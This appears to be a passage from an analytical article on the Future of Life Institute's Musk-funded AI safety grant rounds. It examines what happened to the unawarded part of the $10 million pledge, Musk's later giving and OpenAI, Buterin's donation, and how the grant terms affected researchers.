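When Open Philanthropy wrote about its own 2017 grant to FHI, it thought the benefits of giving FHI more money might diminish quickly, because a substantial part of FHI's most influential work came from Bostrom, whose own research already had funding. The same reasoning applies equally to FLI's funding of FHI.

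The best argument for the 2015 money is that it came early. FLI announced the strategy centre's grant in July 2015, five months before the Leverhulme award and 20 months before Open Philanthropy's first large grant to FHI. Even if another donor would eventually have paid for a policy post at FHI, Brundage might have started a year or two later and missed the February 2017 workshop that led to the report on malicious uses of AI.

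By 2018 this argument was much weaker for Dafoe's programme, which already had Open Philanthropy's support and was limited more by hiring than by money. FLI's grant mainly gave it a second funder and perhaps some independence from its main donor.

Han's $224,747 grant was smaller but may have added more. He worked at Teesside, which was not among the few institutes that Open Philanthropy supported, and his subject was unusual enough that few AI safety donors would have looked for it. He could have applied to a public research council, but in 2018 it was far from certain that one would accept a mathematical model of a race to build AGI as a reasonable use of public money.

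## Why no further Musk-funded round followed

Musk made one pledge of $10 million, and FLI awarded about three quarters of it in two rounds. No published record accounts for the rest. Musk's foundation gave FLI another $4 million in 2021, but that money does not seem to have paid for a grant competition. Neither Musk nor FLI appears to have said publicly why there was no third round. Judging from the dates and amounts, the most likely reason is that Musk had promised a fixed sum and afterwards put most of his money into other things.

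### What happened to the $10 million

When the Future of Life Institute announced the first awards in July 2015, it planned to spend "the remaining $4M" on whichever areas proved most promising. Three years later it awarded half of that money, which came from the same pledge rather than a new gift.

The amount left over depends on the 2015 total, for which FLI has published several figures. The table subtracts Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 from each figure and adds the $2,000,036 from 2018.

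| Figure used for 2015 | Musk's part of 2015 | Musk's part of both rounds | Left of the $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's rounded total, $6.5 million | $5.31 million | $7.31 million | $2.69 million |
| Sum of the listed awards, $6.70 million | $5.52 million | $7.52 million | $2.48 million |
| All the money available, $7.19 million | $6.00 million | $8.00 million | $2.00 million |

The middle row is the most reliable because it is the sum of the individual awards. On that basis, FLI left about $2.5 million of the pledge unawarded, more than it gave out in the whole 2018 round.

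FLI's annual reports narrow down where that money could have gone. The *2016 Annual Report* states that 84% of that year's $2.6 million in spending went to AI research. The *2017 Annual Report* (2018) gives 61% of $2 million. The reports for 2015 and 2018 have similar breakdowns.

| Year | FLI's total spending | Share for AI research | Amount for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.9 million | 89% | $2.58 million |
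| 2016 | $2.6 million | 84% | $2.18 million |
| 2017 | $2.0 million | 61% | $1.22 million |
| 2018 | $3.0 million | 75% | $2.25 million |
| All four years | $10.5 million | 78% | about $8.2 million |

The $8.2 million is slightly less than the $8.7 million in awards, possibly because some of the 2018 projects had payments still to come. It is too small to include another large set of research grants before 2019.

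FLI cannot have spent all of the missing money on its other activities by then either. Excluding Open Philanthropy's contribution to the grants, FLI spent $9.3 million over the four years. Even if Musk had paid for all of that, including every conference, video and salary, about $0.7 million of his pledge would have been left. The actual remainder was probably much larger, because other donors supported the work outside the grants programme. FLI thanked Musk specifically for making the grants programme possible, and it thanked Tallinn and several others for the rest.

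The public record does not show what happened to the unspent part of Musk's pledge after 2018. FLI may have made smaller grants without a public competition, the money may have stayed in the donor-advised fund, or Musk may never have paid it. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which held the fund, does not have to publish the balance of an individual account or list the grants made from it.

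Inside Philanthropy's *Musk Foundation* says the foundation gave FLI the full $10 million in 2015. If that is right, Musk had already given away the remainder, and it could go only to charity. But Inside Philanthropy may have relied on the announcement, and the rule that FLI spend $2 million a year suggests that Musk could have paid in instalments. FLI's report for 2016 gives some support to the idea of instalments. Donors gave $3.3 million to its projects that year, although only eight gave $5,000 or more. A large payment from Musk would explain the total, but FLI did not publish what each donor gave.

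### The $4 million gift in 2021

The clearest evidence that Musk gave again is his foundation's tax filing for 2021. *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022) reported that it lists $4 million for FLI, twice the size of the 2018 round. Musk was still an FLI adviser at the time.

The 2021 payment matches the $4 million that FLI was expecting in 2015, but at most part of it could have been the unpaid remainder of Musk's $10 million pledge. His money had already covered about $7.5 million of awards, and another $4 million brings the total to about $11.5 million. At least $1.5 million of the payment was therefore new.

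The gift attracted little attention until March 2023, when FLI published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Musk signed it. A Reuters story, carried by Kitco as *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023), described FLI as "primarily funded by the Musk Foundation", citing the European Union's transparency register, a public list of organisations that try to influence EU policy. DW, the German broadcaster, repeated the description.

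Reuters soon changed it. Its 31 March story, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, carries a correction that calls the foundation "a major, not the primary donor". The revised first story, as SABC News published it, also names two other donors from the register, Founders Pledge (a London charity whose members promise to give away part of their wealth) and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The revised story gives no amounts or years.

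The entry is most likely based on Musk's 2021 gift of $4 million. But Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI $665.8 million in cryptocurrency that same year, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles donors and nonprofits. Musk's gift was 0.6% of the two combined, so an entry for 2021 that put the Musk Foundation first must have left Buterin out. If the entry covered an earlier year, Musk must have made another gift.

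The Silicon Valley Community Foundation is also on the list, and some of the unawarded $2.5 million may have reached FLI under its name. But the foundation manages accounts for many other donors, any of whom could have been the source.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) does not discuss Musk's money, although critics had made an issue of it. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and dismissed the idea that it was meant to slow Musk's competitors.

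Musk does not seem to have given FLI a significant amount since then. FLI's income in 2022 was about $10,000, according to its *2022 Annual Report* (2023). In 2023 it was $624,714, including $600,000 from one unnamed individual. For 2025, FLI's entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2026) attributes almost all of about €38.5 million in donations to the Lightcone Foundation. All other donors together gave between €20,000 and €40,000.

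### A fixed sum for one programme

Musk may have made no new pledge after 2018 because he never meant to become a regular funder. He named a sum in January 2015 and capped the first round at $6 million of it. FLI's announcement that July said he had decided "to seed the research program", and FLI still calls his contribution seed funding. Seed money normally starts something in the hope that others will continue it, and Open Philanthropy joined the first round within months.

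FLI's plans also indicate that, only seven months after announcing its second grant competition, it did not expect a third. At the end of 2016 it hoped to expand the grants programme and support more teams, and in its report for 2017 it looked forward to running a second competition. But when Tegmark set out the coming year in the report for 2018, in February 2019, he mentioned results from the existing grants and new initiatives from a recent conference, and no third competition.

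This explains why there was no new gift, but not why FLI left a quarter of the old one unawarded. The remaining $2.5 million could have funded a round slightly larger than the one in 2018. FLI may have wanted a reserve to extend successful projects, since it had told the 2018 applicants that a few might be offered more money later. It may also have lacked the staff for another round. FLI later said that before 2021 it was largely volunteer-run, with only "a bare handful of staff", and its biggest undertaking of 2018 was preparing the conference. Reviewing 181 applications to make ten awards was a lot of work for an organisation of that size.

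### The move to OpenAI

Musk was already considering a different approach before FLI announced its first awards. In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed him to suggest that someone other than Google should develop advanced AI first, according to emails made public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. FLI paid outside researchers to study how to make AI safe, whereas OpenAI would build AI itself and, at least at first, share the results widely. Musk argued that wide access was the best protection against misuse, a view that supported creating an organisation like OpenAI and that Bostrom examined in his paper on openness.

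Musk also gave much more to OpenAI. *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* (Mathews, 2023) calls him its biggest initial donor. OpenAI has put his contributions at less than $45 million, or up to six times what he provided for FLI's two rounds. Some of this may have passed through the Musk Foundation's largest grant of 2016, $37.8 million to a provider of donor-advised funds, which InfluenceWatch found in the foundation's tax filing. The amount is about right, but such a filing doesn't list the final recipient, so the foundation's filings alone aren't enough to work out how much Musk gave to AI safety.

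The timing only partly fits the idea that OpenAI replaced FLI in Musk's plans. FLI kept paying its grantees in 2016 and 2017, while Musk was supporting OpenAI, and he attended FLI's conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. By the time of the second round, his relations with OpenAI had deteriorated. In September 2017 he told its other leaders that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying, and he left its board in February 2018. If OpenAI had been the only thing keeping him from giving more to FLI, 2018 or 2019 would have been a natural time to return.

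The 2018 awards required no new funding decision from Musk because they came from the pledge he made before OpenAI existed, so they are poor evidence of his interest in FLI at that point. OpenAI is still a good explanation for why he did not add to the pledge in 2016 or 2017. It is a weaker explanation for 2019 and 2020, unless his experience there had put him off funding AI research through nonprofits altogether. Nothing he is known to have written about FLI suggests that it had.

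### Building companies instead

Musk has spent far more on companies than on grants for AI research, and in 2023 he founded his own AI developer, xAI. This was five years after FLI's second round, so it cannot explain why a third did not follow soon afterwards. It could explain why Musk has not funded FLI since the 2021 gift, although FLI's income had already fallen to almost nothing in 2022.

FLI has for some time refused money from large technology companies and developers of artificial general intelligence, and the latest version of its *Finances* page lists Anthropic and "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI" as examples. The rule covers companies, and FLI does not say whether it would accept money from Musk himself or from his foundation, whose wealth comes largely from Tesla shares. But FLI campaigns for strict regulation of AI developers, and it would find it awkward to run a grant round in the name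 of a man who owns one, a problem neither side had in 2015.

### How the Musk Foundation gives

Musk's foundation had enough money for another round, at least after 2020. Musk gave it $5.7 billion of Tesla shares in late 2021, and it ended the year with $9.4 billion. It gave about $160 million to nonprofits that year, of which $4 million (2.5%) went to FLI. The largest grants were $55 million to St Jude, a children's hospital in Memphis, and $54 million to the X Prize Foundation, which runs a competition for removing carbon from the air.

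US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, though they may make up a shortfall later. Inside Philanthropy's *Elon Musk Sent Most of His Charitable Dollars in 2022* reported that the Musk Foundation fell short in both 2021 and 2022 and still had $234 million to distribute. Another round the size of FLI's second would have used less than 1% of that.

A *New York Times* analysis, republished in the Deccan Herald, found that about half of the foundation's donations in 2021 and 2022 had some link to Musk, his employees or his businesses. The gift to St Jude helped an important SpaceX customer meet a fundraising pledge, and other money went to the Texas county where SpaceX launches its rockets. Fortune (2024) also listed Ad Astra, a small nonprofit school Musk set up, among the beneficiaries. Giving in 2024 followed a similar pattern. Grantable, a database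 of funders, puts that year's grants at $474.3 million, with 82% of the itemised money going to Texas.

Safe AI development is still one of the foundation's five official areas of interest, alongside renewable energy, space exploration, children's medicine and science education. But the foundation is poorly equipped to support a research field. Its 2021 filing lists three directors, including Musk, and no employees, and it does not accept unsolicited proposals. To run an open competition, it would need a partner like FLI to find applicants and arrange expert review.

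Musk's foundation has no staff or regular programme, so its grants probably depend on what interests Musk at the time and who has his attention. In 2022 several recipients told Bloomberg that their main contact at the foundation was Igor Kurganov, a former professional poker player active in effective altruism. Kurganov's involvement might help explain the 2021 gift to FLI, although Alexander saw few other signs that the movement had influenced Musk's giving.

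All of these figures are from 2021 or later, when the foundation was much richer than in 2018. They are consistent with Musk giving large sums for particular purposes and then moving on, but they are not direct evidence of what he was thinking when the second round ended.

### Buterin's gift and FLI's later finances

Buterin's donation removed FLI's need for another Musk pledge. It was worth more than 60 times Musk's $10 million, but cryptocurrency prices vary a lot, so FLI may have received less when it sold. Buterin attached no conditions. In July 2021 FLI announced a $25 million grant programme with his money, according to iiab.live's *Future of Life Institute*, a copy of the Wikipedia article.

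This came too late to explain the gap after the 2018 round. For nearly three years, FLI had neither a new pledge from Musk nor a replacement. Open Philanthropy gave it modest general grants in that period, $100,000 in 2019 and $176,000 in 2020. A third competition would have been useful to FLI then, and the unawarded part of Musk's pledge was the obvious source of money for it. From the middle of 2021, FLI could run competitions without asking Musk for money.

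It hardly asked anyone. Its donations since then have been tiny compared with its spending:

| Year | New donations | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $10,000 | $4.4 million on its own activities |
| 2023 | $624,714 | $16.3 million |
| 2024 | $85,000 from individuals and new donors | $17 million |
| 2025 | €20,000 to €40,000, apart from the Lightcone Foundation | $46.2 million |

The figures for 2024 come from an earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page, and the 2023 spending figure comes from Grantable. FLI covered the difference from what it calls its endowment, most of which it no longer holds directly. It reported expenses of $379 million in its 2022 tax filing but spent only $4.4 million on its own activities, so it must have passed most of the money to other organisations. It had $11.8 million in assets at the end of that year.

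One of those organisations was the Lightcone Foundation, which FLI set up with a grant of $162.6 million, according to *Future of Life Institute* from Kindora, another grants database. Kindora dates this grant to 2025, probably by mistake, since FLI had only $6.3 million in assets at the end of 2024 and reported $26.7 million in grants for the whole of 2025. The grant fits much better with the large transfers of 2022. The money Lightcone gave FLI in 2025 therefore probably came from Buterin's original gift rather than a new donor.

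FLI gave $26.7 million in grants in 2025, three times the total of both Musk-funded rounds. It has also funded governance work without Musk's money. In 2022 it recommended $1 million for CSER, the Cambridge partner in Bostrom's strategy centre, and $450,000 for a Berkeley programme that trains graduate students in AI policy. Together these grants equal almost half of the governance funding in the 2015 and 2018 rounds, though CSER also studies risks other than AI.

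### What one donor's terms meant for grantees

The conditions on Musk's money affected grantees more than his later loss of interest did. FLI issued multi-year awards as consecutive one-year grants, so the grantees' universities had to approve plans with only one year of funding assured at a time.

A researcher awarded $150,000 over three years might want to hire an assistant when the university has received only $50,000 but reasonably expects the rest. The university can offer a one-year contract, which the best candidates are likely to turn down for something more secure, or a three-year contract, at the risk of having to pay for the last two years itself. A large institute can take that risk more easily than a lone academic, so the arrangement was probably hardest on the smaller policy projects. Open Philanthropy considered it a minor problem and did not change its view of the round because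 of it.

The later payments seem to have arrived. FLI described most of its 2017 grant spending as second instalments, and it was still supporting some first-round projects in 2018, more than two years after Musk helped to found OpenAI. Paying through a donor-advised fund may have protected the grantees, since a donor cannot take back money already in one.

The 2018 winners had less reason to worry about the yearly reviews because, on paper at least, they had most of their money within months of the announcement. FLI reported that most of the $3 million it spent that year went to the ten new teams, which means they received more than $1.5 million of their $2 million, or over three quarters.

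Neither group could count on renewal, whereas a researcher whose project goes well in a public funding agency's programme can usually apply to it again. FHI and Dafoe's team could turn to Open Philanthropy instead, but the researchers working on liability, weapons and jobs had to seek money from ordinary academic funders or move on to other work.

FLI still depends mainly on one donor, but on very different terms. Buterin's gift was unconditional and part of it serves as an endowment, so FLI can promise money years ahead. In 2022, it committed to paying the tuition and living costs of its first eight doctoral fellows in AI safety for the whole of their studies.
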